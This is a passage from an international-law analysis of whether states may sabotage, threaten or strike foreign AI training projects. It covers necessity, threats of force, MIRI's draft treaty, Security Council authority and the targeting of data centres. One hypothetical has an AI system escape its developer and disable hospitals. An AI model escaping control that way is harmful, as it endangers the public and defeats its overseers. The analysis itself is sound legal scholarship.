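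A grave and imminent peril must threaten that interest. *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* helps A on timing because the Court held that a distant peril can be "imminent" if its realisation is already certain and inevitable. A could therefore rely on a disaster several years away, which it could never do in self-defence. But the Court also held that the mere apprehension of a possible peril is insufficient, so the perceived threats to survival that Hendrycks and Khoja describe would not be enough. The Commission allows some scientific uncertainty if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A could argue that a well-documented 10% risk of extinction is itself a peril. This argument is serious, since people evacuate a building long before they are certain it will collapse, but a court would have to accept a risk where the judges in 1997 spoke of certainty.

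Sabotage must be the only way to protect the interest. If A has a lawful alternative, including joint action with other states, the plea fails even if that alternative costs more or is less convenient. Hungary lost partly because it could have addressed its environmental concerns without abandoning the dams. A would have to explain why it could not negotiate inspections, restrict chip sales or warn B about a specific fault in the company's system. It would also have to show that spoiling one training run protected anyone, since the company could repeat it.

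A must not seriously impair an essential interest of B or of the international community. Wasting one company's training run probably would not do so. But if A claims that superintelligence will decide which states survive, B can use the same claim to call its own project essential. A avoids this problem if the danger it cites is human extinction, because B has no interest in building a system that kills its own people.

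Even if A met all these conditions, it might still owe compensation. Article 27 leaves that question open when a state successfully pleads necessity.

Several governments have accepted the plea of necessity for cyber operations. In the CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, Germany says that a state may sometimes respond to a malicious cyber operation with an active operation when it could not rely on countermeasures or self-defence. The Czech position, also collected by the CCDCOE, requires that the state have no other real way to address the peril. A state need not show first that another government caused the emergency. Lahmann (2023), in *The plea of necessity in cyber emergencies*, still finds unresolved doctrinal questions about how the plea applies.

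The German position would fit a case in which an AI system had escaped from B's company and was shutting down A's hospitals. Nobody would have ordered the attack, so A might be unable to attribute it to B, but A could plead necessity for remotely disabling the computers running the system if B could not do so in time. Corrupting a model during training because it might escape one day is a very different case.

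### A state that is racing too

A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed substantially, and not merely incidentally, to the danger. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the Court held that Hungary could not rely on a situation it had helped to bring about "by act or omission".

Suppose A's own companies are also trying to build superintelligence, and B's company is cutting safety tests because it fears they will finish first. A has then helped create the time pressure that it now calls an emergency. If A also sold B the chips, or let its laboratories publish the methods B's company uses, it contributed more. A could reply that private companies did these things, but a government that subsidises its laboratories has itself acted, and one that could restrain them and chooses not to has made the kind of omission the Court had in mind.

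A might also say that its own project is safe and only B's is dangerous. This would help if A could prove it, but B would certainly say the same about its own project. The United States and China would therefore find this condition very hard to meet. A country with no advanced AI industry could meet it much more easily, but would be less likely to have the skills to sabotage a well-protected training run.

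### Why necessity cannot excuse force

On 4 August 1914, Germany's chancellor defended the invasion of Luxembourg and Belgium with the words "necessity knows no law". The International Law Commission calls the episode perhaps the classic abuse of the necessity plea. Article 26 of its articles on state responsibility now bars states from using necessity, or any other excuse in the articles, to justify breaching a peremptory norm such as the ban on aggression.

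Some lawyers have argued that only aggression, the gravest kind of force, breaches a peremptory norm, so a state could still plead necessity for a small use of force. A would want to use this argument in the malware case, where it broke cooling equipment but hurt nobody. The better view, in the Commission's commentary, is that the law on force already contains exceptions for emergencies and Article 25 does not add another. Otherwise a state that failed the test for self-defence could make the same argument again as a plea of necessity.

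The Commission considers the *Caroline* raid to be really a case of necessity, from a time when the law on force was quite different. This explains why Webster's wording closely resembles Article 25, but it does not make necessity a valid excuse for using force today.

### Export controls and visa bans

State A may stop selling chips to State B, whatever its motive, without showing an earlier wrong or a grave danger. No general rule of international law obliges a state to trade with another or to admit its engineers. Such a refusal is retorsion, and the International Law Commission gives embargoes, limits on diplomatic contact and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as examples.

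A treaty can prohibit measures that would otherwise be lawful retorsion. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice found that the American trade embargo was not a prohibited intervention under customary law but did breach a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries. World Trade Organization rules restrict export bans among members, with an exception for essential security interests. China complained to the WTO about American chip controls in December 2022, and the United States replied that national security was not for the WTO to review. Visa bans raise fewer problems, though a host country may have agreed to admit diplomats and delegates to international organisations.

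Retorsion can do great damage and still be lawful. Its availability also weakens A's plea of necessity. If A could still have tightened export controls or barred B's engineers from its own laboratories, it will struggle to show that sabotage was its only option.

### Which acts each route covers

| Act | Countermeasure | Plea of necessity | Retorsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile strike | No, because it is force | No, because it is force | No |
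| Malware that wrecks equipment | No, because it is very probably force | No, because it is very probably force | No |
| Secretly corrupting a training run | Not on the facts of the test case; B has done A no wrong | Very unlikely; A has other options and may have contributed to the danger | No, if it breaches sovereignty or non-intervention |
| Openly interrupting a run that uses stolen weights, with an offer to restore it | Possibly, if the theft was unlawful and A meets the other conditions | Very unlikely, for the same reasons | No, if A enters B's systems without permission |
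| Public threat to strike | No, if it is an unlawful threat of force | No, if it is an unlawful threat of force | Only if the threat is lawful |
| Killing an engineer | No, because it violates fundamental human rights | No | No |
| Chip export ban or visa ban | Needed only if the ban breaches a treaty | Needed only if the ban breaches a treaty | Yes |

A government that secretly sabotages a foreign AI project rarely invokes countermeasures, necessity or retorsion in public, because it cannot defend an operation while denying it. Suppose state A sabotaged state B's project, and journalists or B's investigators exposed it a year later. A could hardly call the sabotage a countermeasure, since it had never asked B to meet its legal obligations. It could still plead necessity, but it would have to explain why it had concealed a danger to everyone instead of asking other governments for help.

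In 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. The French government denied involvement for more than two months. It admitted responsibility after New Zealand police had arrested two of the agents and the French press had uncovered more of the operation. France conceded that the attack had violated New Zealand's sovereignty and international law, apologised, and paid seven million dollars.

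## Whether a public threat to strike is itself unlawful

In the ultimatum case, state A's president publicly promises to strike any project that hands AI research over entirely to AI systems, whereas governments that sabotage in secret avoid legal argument by denying everything. Although A has not used force, it may already have broken the law, because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat of force as well as its use.

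### The rule from the nuclear weapons opinion

The UN Charter does not define a threat. The main rule comes from the advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the International Court of Justice (1996) held that a threat to use force is unlawful if the force itself would be. A state that could lawfully defend itself against an armed attack may therefore announce that it will. Even the governments that defended nuclear deterrence did not claim a right to threaten unlawful force.

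The judges said that a state may not, for example, threaten force to make another state follow or avoid "certain political or economic paths". The ultimatum case is close to this example, because whether to automate AI research is a choice of that kind. A has no right to bomb B's data centre, so under the Court's rule A's president may not threaten to bomb it either.

Nuclear powers have threatened each other for decades, as supporters of MAIM might point out, and the Court did not condemn nuclear deterrence as such. It held that whether deterrence is unlawful depends on the particular use of force a state has in mind, and on whether that use would necessarily be aggressive, unnecessary or disproportionate. Nuclear deterrence usually involves a promise to strike back after an attack, and self-defence allows at least some replies of that kind. A, however, is promising to strike first, in response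 to research. Hendrycks and Khoja stress this difference to answer critics who judge MAIM by nuclear standards, but it also makes MAIM much harder to defend in law.

### What turns words into a threat

Ian Brownlie, a British international lawyer, defined a threat of force in 1963 as an express or implied promise to use force unless another government accepts certain demands. Hood and Cormier (2024), in *Nuclear Threats Under International Law Part II*, use a fuller test. A government makes an unlawful threat if:

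- it promises, openly or by implication, to use force
- it communicates the promise to a particular target, and not just to the world at large
- the promise is credible, meaning that the government has the means and some intention of carrying it out
- the force would be unlawful.

A state can make an unlawful threat by only implying that it will use force. During the Suez crisis of 1956, the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, asked France what its position would be if states with "modern and terrible means of destruction" attacked it. Hood and Cormier treat his question as part of an unlawful nuclear threat.

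Their test does not require a demand. In *Threats of Force and International Law*, a study of what governments have called threats, Kleczkowska (2023) agrees that Article 2(4) does not require one, although most threats come with a demand. A demand is still useful evidence because it shows what the speaker wants and what will happen if the other side refuses.

International courts have decided few cases on threats. In the 1980s, Nicaragua complained that the United States was threatening it by holding military manoeuvres with Honduras near the Nicaraguan border. The International Court of Justice was not satisfied that these manoeuvres broke the ban on threats of force, and barely explained why. Larger troop movements can break the ban. *The Threat of Force as an Action in Self-Defense Under International Law* (Green and Grimal, 2011) reports that Britain considered Iraq's 1994 build-up on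 the Kuwaiti border an unlawful threat.

The case most useful to B is *Guyana v. Suriname* (2007). Both countries claimed an area of seabed where a Canadian company, CGX, was preparing to drill under a licence from Guyana. In June 2000, Surinamese patrol boats approached the company's rig at night and ordered it to leave within 12 hours, warning that the crew would otherwise be responsible for the consequences. The rig left. Suriname argued that its navy was only enforcing the law in its own waters, but an arbitral tribunal found that the warning was closer to a threat of military action and violated the UN Charter. The tribunal rejected Guyana's claim for compensation.

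International Law Observer's *Guyana Suriname arbitration under the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention* calls the tribunal's jurisdiction controversial because a body created under a law-of-the-sea treaty ruled on a breach of the Charter. That criticism doesn't affect the tribunal's view of what counts as a threat. The Surinamese sailors mentioned no weapons and spoke to the crew of a private rig, yet the tribunal found a threat of force for which Guyana could hold Suriname responsible. A therefore could not avoid breaching Article 2(4) by addressing its warning to B's company instead of B's government. B's case is also simpler than Guyana's because nobody disputes that the data centre is on B's territory.

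### Four statements about B's project

Suppose that A's president is choosing between four public statements about B's project.

| Statement | Is it an unlawful threat of force? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "We would regard this with grave concern." | No | It promises nothing, and could lead to a protest or an export ban |
| "All options are on the table." | Possibly; probably if the president is answering a question about air strikes | It implies force only in context |
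| "We will strike any project, in any country, that hands AI research over entirely to AI systems." | Probably | It promises force openly, and B's company is close to the line |
| "B must close the data centre outside its capital by 1 March, or we will destroy it." | Yes | It combines a promise of force with a target, a demand and a date |

In April 2006, a journalist asked President George W. Bush whether his options on Iran included a nuclear strike. He answered in the words of the second statement: "All options are on the table." Hood and Cormier conclude that he made an illegal threat. The journalist's question matters to that conclusion because it established what "all options" covered. If A's president used the phrase unprompted, A could claim that it meant sanctions.

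The third statement is the ultimatum case. A's best defence is that the president addressed every country and singled out none. Hood and Cormier think that most nuclear deterrence doctrines escape Article 2(4) for this reason, but they also look at the context. They concluded that President Vladimir Putin was threatening the NATO countries when he warned "any potential aggressor" of "ominous consequences" on the day Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. They also accept an argument that India's nuclear doctrine, which names no enemy, is directed at Pakistan. If B's company is the only one near A's line, everybody will know which country the president means. A's defence would be stronger if companies in several countries were equally close. Even then, B could point out that the Court did not mention a named target when it set out its rule in 1996.

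B could also cite the UN General Assembly's response to Israel, which destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981 and then threatened to attack similar installations elsewhere in the region. In 1983 the Assembly declared that any threat to destroy nuclear facilities "in Iraq and in other countries" violated the Charter, as Green and Grimal record. Assembly resolutions do not bind states, but this one condemned a threat very like A's threat to bomb research sites wherever they might appear. Given this precedent and the Court's rule, A has probably broken Article 2(4) just by making the speech.

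Even if A's threat is unlawful, B's remedies are limited. A threat is not an armed attack, so B may not use force merely because of the speech. B could demand that A withdraw the threat and, if A refused, take countermeasures such as suspending an aviation agreement. It could also complain to the Security Council, but Kleczkowska finds that international bodies usually only acknowledge such complaints and rarely condemn anyone. In August 2017, President Donald Trump promised North Korea "fire and fury" if it made more threats, and the two governments kept threatening each other until the following spring. The Security Council tightened sanctions on North Korea twice in that time without mentioning the ban on threats, and neither government accused the other of breaking Article 2(4).

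### Whether some threats should be lawful

Most international lawyers accept the Court's rule. Romana Sadurska, its best-known critic, argued in 1988 that a threat is a lesser wrong than the use of force because it destroys nothing. According to the encyclopedia article *Threat of force (public international law)*, she believed an effective threat could be an "economical guarantee against open violence". She thought the United States' response to the 1962 Cuban missile crisis was justified, partly because a state can have legitimate fears for its security even when it has no right to strike first.

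A could use Sadurska's argument with little change. A fears what B will soon be able to do, and a public threat that persuaded B to stop would hurt nobody. But the threat will work only if B believes that A would bomb the data centre. If B refuses to stop, A must either carry out an unlawful attack or lose credibility, and its president may prefer to attack. B could also use the argument to defend a threat to bomb A's missile bases unless A withdrew its ultimatum.

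Hood and Cormier judge the Cuban crisis more severely than Sadurska did. They consider the Soviet missiles in Cuba an unlawful threat from the moment the United States discovered them. They also fault President John F. Kennedy for promising a "full retaliatory response" to a missile launched from Cuba against any country in the Western Hemisphere. Kennedy did not limit the response to what was needed to repel an attack, or make it depend on a request from the country attacked.

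Green and Grimal distinguish two kinds of warning, drawing on Matthew Myers and on Nikolas Stürchler's 2007 study, the most thorough account of how states make and answer threats. A government may say it will use force if the other side attacks, as South Korea did after North Korea shelled one of its islands in 2010. Or it may say it will use force because of something the other side has done or is building. A's president has given the second kind of warning. Green and Grimal are cautious about conclusions drawn from state practice, however, because governments hardly ever defend their threats in legal terms.

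Green and Grimal make a more limited case for lawful threats. They argue that a state should be able to defend itself by threatening force instead of using it, and they rely partly on *Corfu Channel* (1949). After an Albanian battery had fired on British ships, the Royal Navy sent warships past the coast with their crews at action stations to discourage the Albanians from firing again. The Court did not consider this a violation of Albania's sovereignty. Because threats do less harm than force, Green and Grimal would also let a state threaten force in response to a border attack too minor to justify using force in self-defence.

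But they would not allow a threat against a danger that is not imminent, because the state still has time to try lawful means. They considered American threats over Iran's nuclear programme unlawful for that reason. B poses no imminent danger of attack, so their argument doesn't cover the ultimatum.

A's president could lawfully say instead that if B ever uses AI to attack A's nuclear forces, A will defend itself with whatever force is necessary. The president would have to avoid promising more than that. Hood and Cormier find India's nuclear doctrine unlawful because it promises "massive" retaliation whatever the scale of the attack. This speech would not give supporters of MAIM what they want, because it would deter B from using superintelligence against A but not from building it.

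### How clearly to communicate an escalation ladder

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues advise states to adopt "clearly communicated escalation ladders", which run from covert sabotage to physical attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should signal which developments would bring more severe sabotage, and show through smaller steps that they are willing to go further. MIRI's essay on the scheme says deterrence requires, among other things, a clearly communicated red line and a threat that the other side believes.

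Lawyers deciding whether a government has made a threat look for nearly the same things that make a threat an effective deterrent. The more clearly A explains what it will bomb, when and why, the more likely B is to take the threat seriously, and the easier it is for B to prove a breach of Article 2(4). The fourth statement in the table would be the best deterrent of the four and is the most obviously unlawful.

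Hendrycks and Khoja also recommend strategic ambiguity and do not insist on precise red lines. They point out that American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be. But the generals were talking about answering an attack, which A would not be doing. Being vague about where its line lies won't help A legally if it is clear that missiles will follow.

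A would gain more by being vague about the response. If the president promised only "serious consequences", A could say it meant trade restrictions. But B might believe that too, and carry on with the project.

A might instead deliver a clear threat in private. This would be just as unlawful, because A would still have communicated a promise of force to B, but other governments could not condemn a message they had not seen. On one view that Green and Grimal cite, military preparations that the target doesn't know about are not a threat, but for the same reason they cannot deter anyone.

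### Threatening only sabotage short of force

A could remove the upper steps from its ladder. Its president could promise to corrupt the training runs of any company that automates AI research, while ruling out damaging equipment or hurting anyone. Corrupting a training run is probably not a use of force, so threatening to do it is probably not a threat of force. A would have to word the promise carefully, because "We will disrupt the project by any means necessary" would include missiles. A threat to wreck the cooling equipment with malware would very probably still be a threat of force.

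Even the careful version of the threat may be a prohibited intervention. Unlike the corruption case, a public threat includes a demand that B change its AI policy or its company will lose months of work. If B gives in, A has forced it to act against its will, which is how Austria and Estonia define coercion. The African Union would find coercion even if B refused. A could therefore be in a worse legal position for announcing the sabotage than for carrying it out secretly, at least under the rule on intervention.

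A does not face this problem if it threatens only retorsion, such as an end to chip sales.

### Agreements signed under threat

Supporters of MAIM hope that threats will eventually lead to agreements. Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "an organic pathway toward cooperation" and expect it to push reluctant states into arrangements that benefit everyone. *Superintelligence Strategy*, as MIRI quotes it, says that the threat of an attack gives states leverage to demand inspections. MIRI's essay argues that this is circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It adds that a state could instead threaten targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but its rival would have reason to resist such blackmail.

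Suppose B gives in and signs a treaty promising to admit A's inspectors and not to automate AI research. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. The United States has never ratified the convention, but in 1973 the International Court of Justice treated the rule as part of general international law.

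If an AI treaty were void for this reason, B could not keep the parts it liked, because the convention does not allow a state to separate the provisions of such a treaty. B could also comply for several years without losing its objection, though it could lose an objection based on some other defects, such as fraud or error. It could therefore admit inspectors until its company was ready to start the forbidden research, and then announce that the treaty had never bound it.

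B would have to prove its claim. In the 1973 case, Iceland suggested that it had accepted a fisheries agreement with Britain in 1961 under pressure from the Royal Navy. The Court replied that it could not consider so serious an accusation on the basis of a "vague general charge unfortified by evidence". A recording of A's president promising to strike would give B stronger evidence than Iceland had. B would also have to show that the threat procured its consent. If B's own scientists had persuaded its government that automated AI research was too dangerous, A could argue that B would have signed anyway.

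Other governments may not want to declare a useful agreement void. In October 1998 NATO authorised air strikes against Yugoslavia over the violence in Kosovo, and within days Yugoslavia agreed to admit international monitors and allow surveillance flights. The Security Council had not authorised NATO's threat, but it endorsed the agreements. Governments might be just as reluctant to challenge an AI treaty that A obtained by ultimatum if it seemed to be reducing the danger to everyone.

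Article 52 does not cover economic pressure. At the conference that drafted the convention, a group of mostly developing countries proposed extending the article to economic and political pressure. Western governments objected, and the conference condemned such pressure in a separate declaration that does not make treaties void. If A obtained B's signature by restricting chip exports, or by offering to lift the restrictions, B therefore could not use Article 52 to argue that the treaty is void.

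If A has already issued its ultimatum, it could withdraw the threat before negotiations begin and accept the same limits and inspections itself. B would then find it harder to claim later that it had signed out of fear. If B has already signed under threat, A could withdraw the threat and the two governments could conclude the treaty again, so that it rests on B's new consent.

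## Force authorised by the Security Council or by treaty

If the UN Security Council had authorised State A's missile strike, A would not need to show that B was about to attack. A might also have a defence if B had joined a treaty that let members strike forbidden AI projects. The test cases assume neither, but the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI would allow such strikes.

### Whether an AI project could be a threat to the peace

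The Charter does not define the "threat to the peace" that allows the Council to impose sanctions or authorise force, and the Council has applied the term to very different dangers.

| Danger | What the Council found | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, 1990 | Breach of the peace | Imposed sanctions, then authorised states to use "all necessary means" |
| Terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction, 2004 | Threat to the peace | Ordered all states to pass laws against it |
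| North Korea's nuclear test, 2006 | Threat to the peace | Imposed sanctions |
| Attacks on civilians in Libya, 2011 | Threat to the peace | Authorised force to protect civilians |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 | Threat to the peace | Asked states to send help and lift travel restrictions |

The Ebola decision suggests that a danger can qualify even if nobody intends any harm, which would help A if it feared an accident.

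Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is the closest model for a resolution on AI. It requires every UN member to outlaw private efforts to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control the materials for making them, whether or not the member has signed the treaties on those weapons. A similar resolution on AI could require every government to license large training runs and keep track of advanced chips.

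Resolution 1540 would be less useful as a model for action against B. It covers private groups that act without a state's lawful authority, whereas B's government supports the company. It also does not authorise force. In 2004 almost every government wanted to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists, but many governments want advanced AI for themselves.

Governments have not agreed on how the Council should treat AI. *Aware but Unwired*, a September 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, finds that the Council has debated AI repeatedly but has barely worked out when AI could amount to a threat to the peace. The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* reports that UN members disagree on whether the Council should have any role in governing AI.

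If the Council found a threat, it could first call on B to pause the training run while experts examined it. Article 40 of the United Nations Charter provides for such temporary measures, which do not affect either side's legal claims. The Council could then order all states to stop selling chips to B, or authorise force without first imposing sanctions if it thought they would fail.

The Council has never expressly authorised states to bomb a country to stop it from developing a weapon. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq, which followed Iraq's failure to cooperate with UN weapons inspectors. But the United States and Britain relied on older resolutions for that campaign, and Russia and China denied that those resolutions allowed it.

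### The veto and the General Assembly

The United States and China can veto any resolution authorising an attack on their own data centres, and any of the five permanent members could use its veto to protect a friendly country. However, a resolution can pass when a permanent member abstains. China abstained on the use of force against Iraq in 1990, and both China and Russia abstained on Libya in 2011. The Council might therefore authorise force against an AI project in a country that none of the five was willing to protect, particularly if the United States and China had already stopped their own projects.

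In 1950, during the Korean War, the General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution to get around Soviet vetoes in the Security Council. No state has a veto in the Assembly, and the resolution allows it to meet in emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. The Assembly used the procedure in 1956 to call for a ceasefire in the Suez crisis and in 2022 to demand that Russia withdraw from Ukraine.

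Uniting for Peace would not help A much. The resolution mentions armed force only as a response to a breach of the peace or an act of aggression, and B's project would be at most a threat to the peace. The Assembly's recommendations do not bind states, and most lawyers doubt that such recommendations can make otherwise unlawful force lawful. Article 11 of the Charter requires the Assembly to refer any question that requires "action" to the Council, and in 1962 the International Court of Justice interpreted "action" as coercive action.

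The Assembly could still recommend that states stop selling chips to B, which they are generally free to do anyway. But if A bombed the data centre, B could ask the Assembly to treat the strike as aggression and recommend that other states help defend B.

### What the draft treaty would allow

Article XII of the draft treaty lets members take "Protective Actions" against attempts to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt such an agreement. Suppose A and B have both joined, and B's company is training a model larger than the treaty allows.

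A may act if it has "credible evidence" that a state or company is trying to build superintelligence, or imminently intends to. The draft presumes that aim whenever a developer exceeds the training limits without permission. The main limit is 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, released in January 2025. B's company could therefore become a target just by repeating work that another company finished nearly two years ago. The limit is low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. That is a sensible reason for a cautious safety rule, but the low limit also means that A could bomb a project that was nowhere near building superintelligence.

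The action must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. The acting state should first try sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". This exception could easily leave the rule with no effect, since a government that expects superintelligence within months will consider every case time-sensitive.

A may then sabotage the project with cyber operations, seize chips, or destroy hardware and facilities. The missile, malware and corruption cases all involve such acts. The draft does not mention killing researchers. It requires A to minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", but A would still have to obey the stricter law of armed conflict.

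A must publish a statement that explains the operation's purpose, identifies the target and says under what conditions the operation will stop. A may delay the statement for security reasons, but it could not deny the operation indefinitely the way it does in the malware case. This is an important difference from MAIM, whose supporters count deniability as a strength.

A must stop once the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, once B has verifiably surrendered or destroyed the relevant chips, or once A decides that the danger has passed. A may not use the operation to seize territory or resources, or to overthrow B's government.

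In return, B promises not to retaliate against a strike that meets these conditions, even with sanctions, and not to treat it as aggression or as a reason to use force. The promise would be fragile, because if B believed A's evidence was false, it would say that the strike had not met the conditions and that it was free to respond.

An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, reviews each action afterwards. It decides by consensus, so if the United States carried out a strike, it could block a finding against itself. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoided this problem by providing for a 15-member council that decided by majority vote, with no veto. MIRI published that version on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its drafters wrote that they were "not well-versed in international law". Neither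 version requires a member to get approval before it attacks, although prior approval is the main safeguard in the Charter's system for authorising force.

### Whether a state can agree in advance to an attack

The International Law Commission accepts that a state may consent in advance to foreign forces on its territory. The case is harder when the government consented years earlier but objects just before a missile strike.

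Cyprus is the best-known example. In the 1960 Treaty of Guarantee, Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the new country's independence and constitution. If joint action proved impossible, each of the three reserved "the right to take action" to restore the arrangements in the treaty. Turkey relied on this clause when it invaded in 1974, after a coup backed by the military government in Greece. Cyprus has argued that "action" did not include force and that, if it did, the clause conflicted with the Charter. The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention but did not settle what the clause meant, and Turkish troops are still in the north of the island.

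The MIRI draft avoids the first of these arguments because it expressly mentions military action. It also forbids permanent occupation. It would still face the argument that the Charter overrides it.

The African Union's Constitutive Act restricts force more than MIRI's draft, under which a single government could decide to attack and the trigger could be a computing limit. Article 4(h) of the Act gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in response to war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, but only if its Assembly of heads of state and government decides to. In December 2015 the Union's Peace and Security Council proposed sending 5,000 troops to Burundi, but the government objected and the Assembly declined to send them without Burundi's consent. Article 53 of the UN Charter requires the Security Council's approval for enforcement action by regional organisations,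 but lawyers disagree about whether an Article 4(h) intervention would need it.

In *Armed Activities*, the International Court of Justice held that Congo could withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops at any time, without formalities. A could reply that B consented in a detailed treaty that requires 12 months' notice of withdrawal. That is a reasonable answer to a claim that B broke the treaty, but a weaker one to a claim that A used force against B, because B's government plainly objects to the attack when it happens.

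### Whether the Charter overrides the treaty

Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under any other agreement. Whether the treaty conflicts with the Charter here depends on B's consent. If B's advance consent is still valid, A could argue that it is not using force against B within the meaning of Article 2(4). If B can revoke its consent, the ban on force applies and A cannot rely on the treaty.

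The risk to the treaty itself is greater. Under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm at the time states conclude it. As with a treaty signed under threat, states cannot keep the lawful parts. If a court found that Article XII permitted aggression, the rules on inspections, chips and training limits would also be void. A court might avoid this by reading the article to permit only force that the Charter already allows, but then Article XII would add little. The drafters expect governments to divide their proposals among several agreements, and it would be prudent to keep the provisions on force out of the agreement on inspections.

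Governments could also consent to something less violent than a missile strike. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in their large chip clusters that would let either country permanently disable the other's clusters. B would have installed the switch itself, knowing what it did, and A could use it without entering B's territory or killing anyone. B might still object at the last moment, but A would have a much stronger argument that B had consented than it would for a bombing. But both governments may be unwilling to let their rival have such a switch.

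### States that never joined or have left

The draft also permits strikes against states that have never joined, but a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state without its consent. If B had stayed out, it would break no treaty obligation by training a large model, and A could not claim that B had agreed to an attack. The other members might have to accept A's strike as lawful among themselves, but B and every other non-member could call it aggression. The drafters cite the near-universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but that membership gave the parties no right to attack India, Israel or Pakistan, which never joined.

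A state that has left the treaty is in a somewhat different position, because when it joined it accepted the draft's provision that a state remains subject to Protective Actions after withdrawal. A treaty can specify that some obligations survive withdrawal, but the objections based on revoked consent and the Charter would remain. The drafters cite the UN sanctions on North Korea, which had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Security Council imposed those sanctions and did not authorise force.

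The draft tries to close these gaps by claiming that Article 51 covers pre-emptive action against superintelligence, but this is wrong even under the last-window test. States cannot change the Charter's meaning for others by writing their own interpretation into a treaty. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says in one place that the agreement "acknowledges the right of states" to carry out such operations, and in another that it "authorizes" them. Authorization is unnecessary if states already have the right, and a treaty cannot create a right against states outside it.

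The United States and China could instead promise not to veto a Security Council resolution against a forbidden project in a third country. If no other permanent member vetoed the resolution, the Council could authorise measures that would be lawful even against a state outside the treaty. The promise would not prevent the United States or China from blocking action over its own violation, since either could break the promise and cast a valid veto.

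### Why the drafters mention force, and where diplomacy stands

Scher and colleagues considered leaving the threat of force implicit, as similar agreements often do. They made it explicit because they think that the agreement depends on deterrence and that states will be easier to deter if they know what to expect. Writing the rules down also let them limit what an attacker may do. The limits on purpose and duration are useful, and governments could keep them without claiming a new right to attack. For example, members could promise to observe them whenever the Charter allowed the use of force.

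Current diplomacy is far from any such agreement. On 23 November 2026, at the end of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that states should agree on baselines for the most advanced systems and on ways to evaluate and verify risks. He leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes, so his successor will have to pursue the idea. The United States has so far favoured a lighter approach. In September, President Trump brought together technology executives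 who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

Guterres's proposal is closer to the early steps that MIRI suggests than to Article XII. MIRI would have the United States and China first promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then notify each other of major training runs, and only later negotiate limits on training.

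A binding framework of the kind Guterres wants could give A better lawful options, though not a right to bomb B. If B broke a promise to admit inspectors or meet a safety standard, A might be entitled to take countermeasures, which it cannot do while B's research is legal. Independent inspectors could also give the Security Council evidence that did not come from A's intelligence services. If governments adopted only a political declaration, B could ignore it without breaking international law.

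## Data centres as targets under the law of armed conflict

State A's first missile strike on state B would normally start an armed conflict, so A would have to follow the law of armed conflict starting with that strike, whether or not it had a right to use force. That law would restrict what A could bomb even if the Security Council had authorised the attack.

Most of the written rules on targeting are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Russia and Ukraine are parties. The United States, Israel and Iran are not, but its main targeting rules bind them as customary international law.

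### What makes a building a lawful target

Armed forces may attack a building only if it is a military objective, which Article 52 of the Protocol defines by two conditions. The building must make an effective contribution to the enemy's military action, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer the attacker a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A building that fails either condition is a civilian object.

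Michael Schmitt explains in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* that an attacker must apply this test to each object separately. It can't declare a country's whole energy sector a target, or assume that a second bridge qualifies because the first one did. The advantage must also be military, so economic damage to the enemy or pressure on its government to negotiate is not enough. A therefore could not justify an attack by its wish to stop B from overtaking it in trade or science.

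An object can contribute to military action by its nature, location, use or purpose. Unlike a warplane, a commercial data centre is not military by nature. A data centre on an army base might qualify by location. Whether most data centres qualify depends on their use, meaning what the armed forces do with the building now, or their purpose, meaning what the armed forces intend to do with it later.

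Even when the target is a military objective, an attacker may not strike if it expects civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage (the rule of proportionality). It must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm, such as choosing a different weapon. Under the prevailing view, an attacker that doubts whether a building is a military objective must treat it as civilian. Certainty is rare in war, so Klaudia Klonowska and Schmitt argue in a March 2026 analysis for Just Security that the acceptable level of doubt should depend partly on how much civilians would suffer from a mistake.

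### Iran's strikes on Amazon

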